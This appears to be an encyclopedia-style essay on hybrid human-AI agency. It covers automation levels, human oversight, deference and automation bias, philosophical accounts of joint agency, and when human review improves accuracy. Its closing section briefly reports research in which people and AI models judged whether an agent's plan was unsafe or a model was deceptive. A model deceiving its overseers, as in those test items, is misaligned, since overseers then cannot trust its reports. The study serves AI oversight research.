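# Hybrid human-AI agency and the deferral of human judgment to machines

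## How people and AI systems share a decision

Hybrid human-AI agency is action or decision that comes from a person and an AI system working together, where neither alone explains the outcome. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application and a loan officer signs the refusal. To find out why the bank refused the loan, someone would have to look at the officer, the software, and how the bank had joined the two. Similarly, a programmer gives a task to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through many steps with little instruction for each one, and then approves the changes it proposes.

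The vocabulary in this field is loose. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues tried to clarify it in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*. In their usage, "cooperation" implies that each side benefits while keeping its own goals, "collaboration" implies a common goal, and "hybrid" suggests that the processes blend, rather than just the results. The last distinction matters in breast screening, for example, where a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the clinic averages the radiologist's suspicion score with an AI system's score, it combines two results. If the radiologist changes her mind after looking longer at a spot the software circled, the processes blend, and nobody can cleanly separate her opinion from the software's.

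### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree, so a single label such as "automated" doesn't usefully describe the whole process. In the screening clinic, gathering means taking the image and fetching the woman's earlier scans. Analysing means finding and measuring anything suspicious, choosing means deciding whether to recall her, and acting means sending the letter and booking the appointment. Software might fetch the old scans by itself, mark suspicious areas for the radiologist to check, offer no opinion on recall, and send the letter automatically once the radiologist has decided.

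The idea of degrees is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they proposed a scale of ten levels. In substance it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
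| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person |

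The biggest step is probably from level 5 to level 6, because if a person does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, this scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and critics who complained that it gave designers no guidance were faulting it for something it was never meant to do. The 2000 paper went further, offering its stages and levels as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but the evidence for that is shaky. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the effect of automation depended on which part of the task the computer took over, and performance was worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either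 generated them alone. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber in a later exchange, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels therefore work well as a vocabulary but have a weak record of predicting how a given mixture will perform.

### Five ways to divide the work

The ten levels describe what the computer does, but looking at what the machine and the person pass to each other is more helpful for tracing who shaped a decision. Most cases fit one of five arrangements or a mixture of them, and all five can occur in the same clinic.

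In the first arrangement, the AI system advises the radiologist by circling a suspicious area or displaying a score, and she makes the decision. The advice can also come later. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, describes screening sites where the AI could flag a woman's case after two human readers had agreed not to recall her, and the flag sent the case to an arbitrator. In routine use, this step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

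The machine can instead sort cases without giving a verdict on any of them. It can put the most suspicious mammograms at the top of the list, or route the simple ones to a junior colleague. The review cites a hospital where reordering cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a blood clot in the lung. It also cites a simulation with chest X-rays in which the average wait for critical findings fell sharply. In that simulation, the longest wait could grow unless the designers added safeguards, because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

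Under the third arrangement, a person approves what the AI proposes. The AI drafts the report ("no sign of cancer, routine screening in two years") and the radiologist signs or rewrites it. Formally this is close to advice, since nothing happens until she acts. Unlike advice alone, though, the draft makes agreeing faster than disagreeing, because signing takes a second and rewriting takes several minutes.

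In the next arrangement, the AI acts unless a person vetoes it. For example, the AI sends its all-clear letters at six o'clock unless the radiologist stops one, so her silence now counts as approval. This is level 6 on the old scale of automation levels.

Finally, the machine can act on delegated authority. The clinic lets the AI clear every mammogram that scores below a threshold, and no radiologist sees those images. People still choose the threshold and may audit a sample later, but no person decides the individual cases. According to the radiology review, software may filter clear-cut scans, but anything borderline must go to an expert.

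Real workflows combine different ways of sharing a decision. In one design for breast screening, which researchers simulated on more than 280,000 past examinations, the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human reader, and any disagreement goes to a second human. In the simulation, screening performance held steady and the number of second human readings fell by up to 87%. This design delegates authority to the AI when it agrees with the first reader, and otherwise uses it only to sort cases for further human review.

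Designers of AI agents have developed a similar scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the agent's model and tools the same throughout. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user chooses to read. When the user is a consultant, the agent writes the plan itself and asks the user for preferences and expertise. When the user is an approver, it stops only for things like a password or a sign-off on the report's format. An observer gets a finished report, an activity log and an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk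 of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank through the industry's levels of driving automation.

The agent's abilities are the same at every level, so Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how much autonomy it has, and that autonomy need not rise just because capability does. That seems right, but it leaves open whether developers can keep choosing the lower levels under competition.

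### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Human oversight means any arrangement in which people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. Engineers usually describe it in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when a person must act before the machine's output takes effect, as with advice and approval. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself and a person watches and can step in, as with the veto. A human is out of the loop when nobody intervenes in individual cases. Sorting does not fit neatly into one of these categories, because the radiologist is in the loop for every diagnosis but out of it for the order of the queue.

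In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" in a second sense, to describe how a person is working, whatever their job description. An operator who supervises an automated system or passively takes in what it displays is out of the loop, even if their task is to accept or reject the computer's actions. By that usage, a radiologist who signs AI drafts all afternoon is out of the loop even though her formal role puts her in it. The problem was familiar long before modern AI. In *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), the National Research Council observed that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

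### Reliance, deference and influence

Suppose an AI flags a mammogram, and two radiologists, working separately, both recall the woman for more tests. One rechecks the image, finds the distortion the AI marked, and agrees that it looks bad. The other rechecks it, sees nothing wrong, and recalls her anyway because the AI flagged it. Both relied on the AI, since reliance means acting on a machine's output, whether or not one has judged it to be right. Only the second deferred to it, because deference means treating a machine's judgment as more authoritative than one's own because it comes from the machine.

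Deference can be sensible. If the software has the better record on faint distortions, the second radiologist may be right to defer to it, much as a family doctor defers to a cardiologist. But deference can also become automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the lack of one, when accessible evidence contradicts it. This is hard to study because the clinic's records look the same either way, with two recalls that matched two flags. Agreement between person and machine is the easiest thing to log, but it measures only reliance, not how much of that reliance was deference.

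Formal authority also differs from actual influence. Authority is the right to settle a matter, and influence is the difference a person makes to the outcome. If a radiologist signs 1,000 AI drafts in a month and changes five, she had authority over all 1,000 but changed the outcome of only five. If the AI was wrong in five drafts and she corrected all five, her check worked perfectly. If it was wrong in 50, she approved at least 45 mistakes. Her override rate (the share of outputs that a person replaces with another answer) is the same in both cases, so telling whether she is rubber-stamping the drafts also requires knowing how often the AI was wrong.

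It is just as common for a system to influence a decision it has no authority to make. The sorting software in the clinic cannot diagnose patients, but the woman at the bottom of its list gets her answer last. Feng and colleagues point out that a company's safety rules might treat an agent that can earn money entirely on its own as riskier than one that must first ask permission, even though the two carry similar risks if the user only has to click "yes". A law that requires a human reviewer has the same problem, because it is much easier to require reviewers to sign off on a decision than to require them to examine it carefully.

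### Two founding ideas

The idea that people and machines should each do what they do best is usually traced to Paul Fitts, a psychologist who edited a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of eleven statements in full. According to the list, humans surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what was relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once.

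Several entries in the human column are now out of date. Radiologists, for example, want AI to find subtle patterns in images. Fitts and the other contributors expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. Critics such as Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, raise a deeper objection to the method itself. They say it relies on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. A radiologist who is given an AI-drafted report checks its sentences against the image instead of searching the image from scratch, and this different task can go wrong in different ways. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list, arguing that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people hand over a function when the machine does it better. The list explains well why automation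 happens, but it is much less useful for predicting how the person who remains will perform.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who turned to computing, wanted people and computers to work together more closely than a division of labour would allow. He had logged what he did in the hours he counted as work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking things up, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the answer was obvious in seconds. He proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between, fast enough for the two to think together. He expected that in many operations their contributions would blend so thoroughly that analysts would struggle to separate them, which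 is more or less the modern definition of hybrid agency.

### Three positions

Licklider's paper also contains early forms of the three views that now divide the field. The first, which reflects his hope for symbiosis, is that shared decisions combine the strengths of people and machines. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives the standard argument for this view. Human readers tend to err because they are tired, distracted or fail to see something, while AI systems tend to err on images unlike those they were trained on or where the wider context matters. Because these errors overlap only partly, each can catch some of what the other misses, provided the clinic gives each a well-defined role.

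Licklider also noticed systems in which people were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic and did not count them as symbiosis. Critics of human oversight think many of today's arrangements are of this kind, except that a person also signs off on the result. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, argues that the human check is often nominal because machines now produce targets or software changes faster than anyone can weigh them, and people tend to trust machines even after a warning. It concludes that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than no control.

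The remaining view is that the machine should often decide alone. Licklider granted that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and guessed that the partnership before then might last 10 years or 500. Those who defend this view today mostly point to performance. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, told Radiology Today in 2025 that radiologists with AI assistance often do worse than expected, because they sometimes defer too much and sometimes dismiss valid findings. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separating the roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* outlines one version, in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share only the rest. This is well short of full autonomy. Rajpurkar said in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate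 for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that the conversation would change entirely once a system could manage the breadth of work of a senior medical resident, and that this had not yet happened. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy carries more risk than benefit in most cases, but they allow that human intervention can make a result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

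This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what the reviewer is for. If all errors are equally serious, a reviewer improves on a machine working alone only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and whether she does can vary with the task and the generation of software. But someone who believes that a patient has a right to a human decision will still believe it even if the machine makes fewer errors alone.

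## Who is acting when a person and an AI system decide together

Philosophers give four main answers to who acts when a person and an AI system decide together. The machine may be an instrument the person uses, a junior partner she supervises, a part of her mind, or a member of a group that acts as a unit. The choice matters for deference because the theories differ on when a person gives up her own judgment.

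Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a case that can test all four. A taxi driver keeps an AI navigation app running whenever she drives and doesn't question its instructions as long as things seem to go well. She looks at the app instead of street signs. She gets around the city very competently this way, and perhaps more safely, since the app shows her speed limits and roads to avoid, but she could hardly navigate without it.

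Suppose that one evening the app directs her towards a bridge. She sees a sign saying the bridge is closed, but assumes the app is more up to date and drives on. The bridge is indeed closed, and her passenger misses a train.

### The machine as an instrument

The simplest answer is that the driver chose the bridge and the app was her tool. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) defends a version of this answer that still counts the machine as an agent. He borrows three conditions for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how its surroundings are, has states that specify how they should be, and can intervene when the two don't match. These conditions are easy to meet. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, meets them because it represents the board, aims to win and makes moves that tend to lead to a win. A navigation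 app arguably meets them too, since it tracks the car, stores a destination and issues new directions when the car strays, although it can only intervene through the driver.

Köhler calls such a system a minimal agent, in contrast to a moral agent, who can be responsible for what they do. People have long used minimal agents as instruments, for example when they ride horses or search for drugs with dogs. A police officer who uses an attack dog has to know the risks, make sure the dog is properly trained and keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler thinks that users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over an AI system than over an animal. An unpredictable system is still an instrument, so someone who sends an armed robot into battle without knowing what it will do has used it recklessly.

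On this theory, the driver can follow every instruction and keep her judgment, just as a sailor can steer by a compass. She still has to judge whether the app is good enough for this trip, given what she can see through the windscreen, and she gave up that judgment at the sign. The theory explains the bridge case better than it explains an ordinary evening drive. A hammer serves a purpose the carpenter has already settled, whereas the app supplies part of the decision, so calling it an instrument doesn't explain how the driver came to take one street rather than another.

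### The machine as a supervised partner

Köhler, who sees the person as using a tool, was replying to *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, in which Nyholm (2017) sees the person and the machine as partners. Nyholm sorts agency by what an agent can do. Basic agency means pursuing a goal on the basis of representations of the world, and principled agency means doing so within rules. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority who watches the agent and can stop it or take over. Responsible agency, which adults normally have, is the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and respond by defending or changing them.

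Nyholm argues that a self-driving car has some kinds of agency. It uses its sensors to steer towards a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to a driver who can take control or to engineers who can update its software. But he argues that it lacks responsible agency, because it can't discuss its reasons.

Supervision alone doesn't make an agent a partner. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own. But if the parent asks her to rake leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm says the two are acting together because she is serving a goal the parent set, even if she does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, since it never decides for itself to go to the grocery store.

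In the taxi, the driver enters the destination, the app works out the route, and a company maintains the app. Nyholm discusses a similar case in which a traveller sets the goal and a car company determines how to reach it. He concludes that the car is collaborating with both. So the driver, the app and the app's company all had a part in taking the passenger to the bridge.

The driver is an awkward fit as a supervisor, though. Nyholm would identify the human most responsible for a self-driving car by asking who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it, and who is best placed to watch what it does. The taxi driver can see the road and ignore the app, but she can't take over the navigation because she can't find her way without it. On Nyholm's theory, she gives up judgment when she stops supervising, presumably whether she has stopped paying attention or has become unable to correct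 what she sees. This reverses Nyholm's account, in which machines defer to people, because the driver defers to the app and only a company outside the car still supervises the route.

### Can a person and an AI agent act together?

Köhler accepts that current machines have supervised agency but denies that this makes them anyone's partners. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street are not taking a walk together. For that they need a shared intention, and philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is. Margaret Gilbert thinks the parties must take on obligations to each other, which by Köhler's reading only moral agents can do. John Searle thinks shared intentions are a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out software. Köhler decides that Nyholm's best chance is Michael Bratman's account, which is less demanding. Suppose Anna and Ben are painting a house. On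 Bratman's account, they share an intention to paint it if:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both of these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together. (If Anna's plan needs red walls and Ben's needs blue ones, the plans don't fit.)
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A self-driving car can do its job without meeting any of these conditions. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, the car aims at an address, and neither has to intend that *they* drive home. Köhler also considers the reply that Nyholm means a hierarchy, in which one party gives orders and the other adopts them as part of its plans. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, has extended Bratman's account to cover such cases, but his extension keeps condition 1, so the car still doesn't qualify. Even Nyholm's examples of a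 parent and child acting together may not need a theory of collaboration. Nyholm imagines an adult who robs a bank with a child holding the gun, and Köhler says the adult is using the child as an instrument.

The objection seems right for the taxi app. The app needs a position and a destination to plan a route, but it doesn't need to represent the driver as having her own intentions.

The AI agents of 2026 are a harder case. Köhler's conceptual point that supervision is not enough for acting together still holds, since it doesn't depend on the state of the technology. But he also expected most near-future systems to lack the capacities that Bratman's conditions require, and that now looks less secure. An agent that works on software with a programmer can write a plan, show it to her, revise it when she changes hers, and leave some steps to her. This looks a lot like fitting plans together.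 Köhler and Nyholm both assume that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, so neither can dismiss the agent's plan just because it is software. Köhler left open whether an AI system could meet Bratman's conditions.

Condition 1 is the difficult one. The agent has to intend that *the two of them* fix the software, and not only that the software gets fixed. These intentions would lead to different behavior if, say, the programmer had kept one part of the job for herself and was taking all day over it. An agent that intended the joint project would wait or offer help, while an agent that intended only the result would write her part for her. An agent's behavior in such cases is better evidence of its intention than whether it says "we", since models learn from human writing, in which people say "we" constantly. Whether the condition is met probably varies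 between agents, and even between instructions given to the same agent. So Köhler's objection no longer excludes every existing system, but anyone who claims that a person and an agent acted together still has to show that the agent's plan depended on the person's.

Bratman's account also explains fairly precisely how a person can drop out of a collaboration. A programmer who approves every step without reading it may sincerely intend that she and the agent fix the software together, but she no longer has a detailed plan of her own that the agent's plan could fit with.

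Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, rejects the view, which Köhler and Nyholm both accept, that the machine is an agent. An influential test by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders counts a system as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can operate without direct control, and adapts. An AI system that reroutes a car around an obstacle without telling the driver passes this test, but so does an octopus's tentacle. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. Each tentacle controls where it bends when it fetches an object, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is detached. Even so, its movements only make sense as part of what the octopus is doing, and Figà-Talamanca argues that an AI system's actions likewise only make sense as part of what the people around it are doing. On this view, an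 AI system is a "responsive and contested" scaffold: a piece of the environment that people use, that changes its behaviour somewhat independently, and whose actions are hard to assign to an owner.

The comparison may imply more than Figà-Talamanca wants. A tentacle is part of the octopus, so if the app relates to the driver as a tentacle does to an octopus, the app is part of the driver.

### The machine as part of the person

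Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that the mind can extend beyond the skin and skull, because the environment can play an active role in driving thought. Their best-known example, which Gertler summarises in a critique, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, it should have the same status as memory, provided it is constantly available, easy to consult and reliable.

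In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold apply this idea to AI. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that is closely coupled to a person and improves her thinking only for as long as she has it. Sometimes her own ability withers in the meantime, so losing the extender leaves her worse off than before she used it. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a machine E, A+E for a collective of the two, and A←E for a person whom the machine replaces or overrides.

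Someone who gives a program a whole novel to translate, for example, has handed the task over. Someone who works with the program sentence by sentence, leaving it the easy ones and correcting its mistakes, is extended by it, and can translate better than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that E's lack of autonomy is crucial here. If E were autonomous, the pair would be collaborating, which is A+E. The same language model could therefore be a plausible extender when it suggests the next phrase to someone writing a report, but a poor one when it works as an AI agent for an afternoon and returns a finished report.

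Telakivi and colleagues present the taxi driver as an example of A[E], and she passes the removal test because she loses her skill at navigating without the app. On this theory, the extended driver chose the bridge, so there was no second party to defer to. Her mistake was like trusting an out-of-date memory over a sign in front of her. The theory also changes the position of the company that runs the app. On Nyholm's view, a company that updates the software is supervising a partner, whereas on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's view it is altering part of the driver's mind. They argue that nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission.

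In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) extends the idea from thinking to action. He argues that AI is neither a mere tool nor human-like, partly because it learns from data that people help produce and that already carry human purposes. On this account, if the taxi app learned its routes from other drivers' trips, the driver's choice would be an extension of their choices as well as her own.

An extended person gives up judgment when A[E] turns into A←E, which can be hard to see from outside because the person and the machine are still in the same places. The translator keeps using her own judgment because she knows where the program tends to fail and steps in there. The taxi driver does nothing like this with her routes, so although Telakivi and colleagues call her extended, she seems close to being replaced as a navigator. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry that if the law restricts only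 autonomous systems, companies could exploit this ambiguity by seating a person in front of such a system and calling the result an extended human. They call such people extended "zombies".

### How an extender changes moral agency

If a machine can become part of a person, adding or removing it might change whether she is a moral agent. Telakivi and colleagues adapt three conditions for moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They then imagine six people with devices that are mostly feasible but not yet in use.

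| Condition | A device that restores it | A device that undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has a severe personality disorder and can't control her impulses. A smart shirt helps her to do so. | Reko's digital assistant plans his days and prompts him constantly, until his choices come from the device. |
| Moral deliberation | Riku can't read emotions, so he doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A helmet detects the signs for him. | Jari's memory enhancer sometimes shows him events that never happened, and he bases his moral reasoning on them. |
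| Motivation and ability to act | Lisa is depressed. She knows what she ought to do but can't start. A pump tracks her moods and releases chemicals that lift them. | Sari leaves hard moral decisions to a "moral enhancer". Its prompts don't feel like her own, and she loses the motivation to follow them. |

The changes can be partial. Riku was already a moral agent in most of his life, and the helmet lets other people hold him responsible in a class of social situations where they couldn't before. Telakivi and colleagues think motivation is probably the hardest of the three capacities to supply from outside.

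Telakivi and colleagues also notice an asymmetry in how people describe these cases. It seems natural to say that Mari, Riku and Lisa each make up a moral agent together with their device, but more natural to say that Reko, Jari and Sari are moral agents whose devices are getting in the way. Telakivi and colleagues defend treating the cases differently. They argue that what makes up an agent is a separate matter from what makes up a process of thought, and that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent. This is reasonable, but it means that asking whether the app is part of the driver can't settle whether she has given up her judgment, because we would first have to know whether the app was helping her judgment or suppressing it.

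In the taxi, the app probably strengthens the second condition most of the time, because a driver who knows the speed limit outside a school is better able to think about what she owes the children there. All three conditions held at the bridge, since the driver saw the sign, could have thought about it, and could have stopped. She deferred to the app without losing any of her moral agency. Her position would be more like Reko's if the app also chose her passengers, hours and breaks, and she had come to feel that it was running her day.

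### Person and machine as a collective agent

The last theory treats the pair as a single agent. The obvious precedent is a company, which can pursue a goal for decades while its staff come and go. List (2021) compares such groups to AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions.

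List compares a machine with a group. Whether a person and a machine can form a group is a separate question. Telakivi and colleagues mention a debate about whether people and AI agents could share moral responsibility for the results of their interaction. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who helped write the taxi example, contributed to that debate in 2019.

Together, the driver and the app meet List and Pettit's three conditions for agency: they represent the city and the traffic, have a destination, and correct their course when they stray from it. But the driver also meets these conditions alone, and the app arguably does too, so meeting them doesn't explain why the two should count as one agent.

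*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) offers three criteria for hybrid collective agency, none of which requires the machine to be conscious. Goal alignment means the human and machine parts share a unified set of goals. Functional complementarity means they contribute different abilities and together do what neither could do alone. Stable interactivity means the connection between them is lasting and reliable, and continually adjusts as circumstances change. In the paper's example, human operators and drones are working in a flood, and the AI component departs from its preset protocol and puts evacuating people ahead of fighting a fire because the whole system is committed to rescue.

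The driver and her app are clearly complementary, since she handles the car and watches the road while it searches the map. Their goals match less well if the app minimises travel time and she wants the cheapest trip for her passenger. They interact every day, but the interaction described in the paper involves adaptation on both sides, as when a radiologist learns to interpret an AI system's confidence levels and typical errors while the system improves from her feedback. An app that recalculates the route after a missed turn does little of this mutual adaptation.

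The human in the paper's collective agent is still an agent herself, and can adjust the machine and steer the system's goals. The paper contrasts this with a body, which is an agent although its cells are not. A person who gave up her judgment would then become something like a cell. The taxi would still deliver passengers, but the driver would no longer have a say in how. The paper describes a hiring committee that has moved partway toward this. Its members stop examining an AI system's ratings of applicants, and the committee discriminates more than its members would have by themselves.

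The main objection to theories of this kind is "cognitive bloat". A scholar who constantly uses Google and Wikipedia while writing a philosophy paper relies on both in her reasoning. If contributing to reasoning is enough to make something part of a thinking system, then servers she has never seen are part of her mind, which is absurd. A broader account of shared agency is even more vulnerable to this objection. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* describes agency in healthcare as emerging from interactions among staff, patients, digital instruments and machine learning systems, and includes the organisations and infrastructure that a robot depends on. It is hard to say where such a list should end. Robert Rupert, an early critic of the extended mind, made a different objection, that notebooks don't behave like memory. Old memories interfere with new ones, and people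 remember things better when they have produced them themselves, but neither effect occurs in a notebook.

The 2025 paper replies that an AI system, unlike a notebook, changes in response to its user while its output changes how the user thinks. It also tightens the test, counting a component as a member only if it is inseparable from how the whole system processes information and the system can't do without it. This excludes Wikipedia, but it may also exclude nearly everything else. The paper says that only such deep integration produces a collective agent, yet it concedes that AI used in medical diagnosis lacks it. It also lists measuring this integration among the unsolved problems.

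Under the stricter test, the app is only a tool for a taxi driver who knows the city, because she could switch it off and carry on. It has a better claim to belong to a joint agent when the driver would be lost without it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's removal test works in the same way. Oddly, on both theories, the more of the navigation a driver hands over to the app, the stronger the case that the two form a single agent, which would mean she hasn't handed it to a separate party.

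## When a person and an AI system together do better than either alone

To judge whether a pairing of person and AI is worth having, researchers compare it with two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than either alone. If a doctor is right for 70% of patients, an AI system for 90%, and the doctor using the system for 80%, there is augmentation because the doctor has improved, but no synergy because the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes.

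### The arithmetic of a human check

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides whether to pay or refuse each claim, and an employee reviews every decision before it takes effect. The system is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Their joint accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she fixes. Her check improves on the machine only if *f* is below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. For 10,000 claims, this gives:

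| Machine's accuracy | Share of right answers spoiled | Errors fixed (*c* = 40%) | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 200 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 96.05% |
| 95% | 3% | 200 of 500 | 285 of 9,500 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 1% | 40 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.41% |

The reviewer in the last row is as good as the one in the first row, but she makes the result worse because the better machine gives her few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. She improves the result only if she is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. That factor is 19 for a machine that is right 95% of the time and 99 for one right 99% of the time. A reviewer who overrules at random will worsen the results of any machine that is right more than half the time.

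This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose the 40 errors she fixes in the last row are all valid claims the machine refused, and the 99 right answers she spoils are all invalid claims she pays. The check is worth having if wrongly refusing a claim is at least two and a half times as bad as wrongly paying one. In general, the limit on *f* is multiplied by the ratio of the value of fixing an error to the harm of spoiling a right answer. Someone who cares mainly about one kind of mistake can therefore reasonably want a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy.

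Real reviewers can fall on either side of the limit. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven sets of results in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The counts are detailed enough to calculate *c* and *f*. In one study of knee scans, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. The radiologists ended up with the right answer in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, but they also ended up with the wrong answer in 20% of the cases it got right, above the limit of 16%. Together they scored 77%, one point better than the radiologists alone and three points worse than the AI.

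In another study, endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. They caught only 42% of the tool's errors, but they wrongly overruled just 5.5% of its right answers, well below the 15.5% that would have erased their advantage over the tool. Their accuracy with the tool was 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the tool alone. They caught a smaller share of errors than the radiologists did but gained more, because their tool was less accurate and they rarely overruled it when it was right.

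The override formula only tests whether the pair beats the machine. For synergy the pair must beat the person too, and Campagner and colleagues prove a symmetrical result for this. It assumes that when the doctor and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final one. Synergy then occurs exactly when the doctor is right more often than wrong where she prevails over the AI, and the AI is right more often than wrong where it prevails over her. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the first condition is enough, since a pair that beats the AI also beats the doctor.

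Three of the seven studies showed synergy. Clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three, though by only about one point in one of them, and less accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. They may be right, but the arithmetic would produce some of the same pattern even if the doctors behaved no differently, because a better machine lowers the limit on *f*.

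### Shared blind spots

The catch rate *c* depends on the machine as well as on the reviewer. If an insurer's model makes errors on claims with ambiguous paperwork, and such paperwork also confuses the reviewer, she will catch few of its errors however carefully she reads. Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when the person is equally likely to err whether or not the machine does, and 1 when they always err on the same cases.

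Suppose the person and the machine are each right on 80% of 10,000 cases, and a perfect referee picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 400 cases, so the referee is right on 96%. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 1,200 cases, and the referee's accuracy falls to 88%. At a correlation of 1, both are wrong on the same 2,000 cases, so the second opinion adds nothing and the referee's accuracy is 80%.

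Real referees are imperfect and usually have to go by how confident each side is. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, studied every rule that uses only the two answers and their confidence levels. In their model, once the two sides' errors overlap beyond a certain point, no such rule can outperform the better side alone. As the overlap grows, more of the remaining disagreements are cases where both sides are unsure, so confidence no longer shows which to believe. The result doesn't cover discussions in which the person and the machine work out an answer that neither had at the start.

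People's mistakes seem to overlap less with AI models' mistakes than the models' mistakes overlap with each other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions to online raters and to two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Majority answers from groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%.

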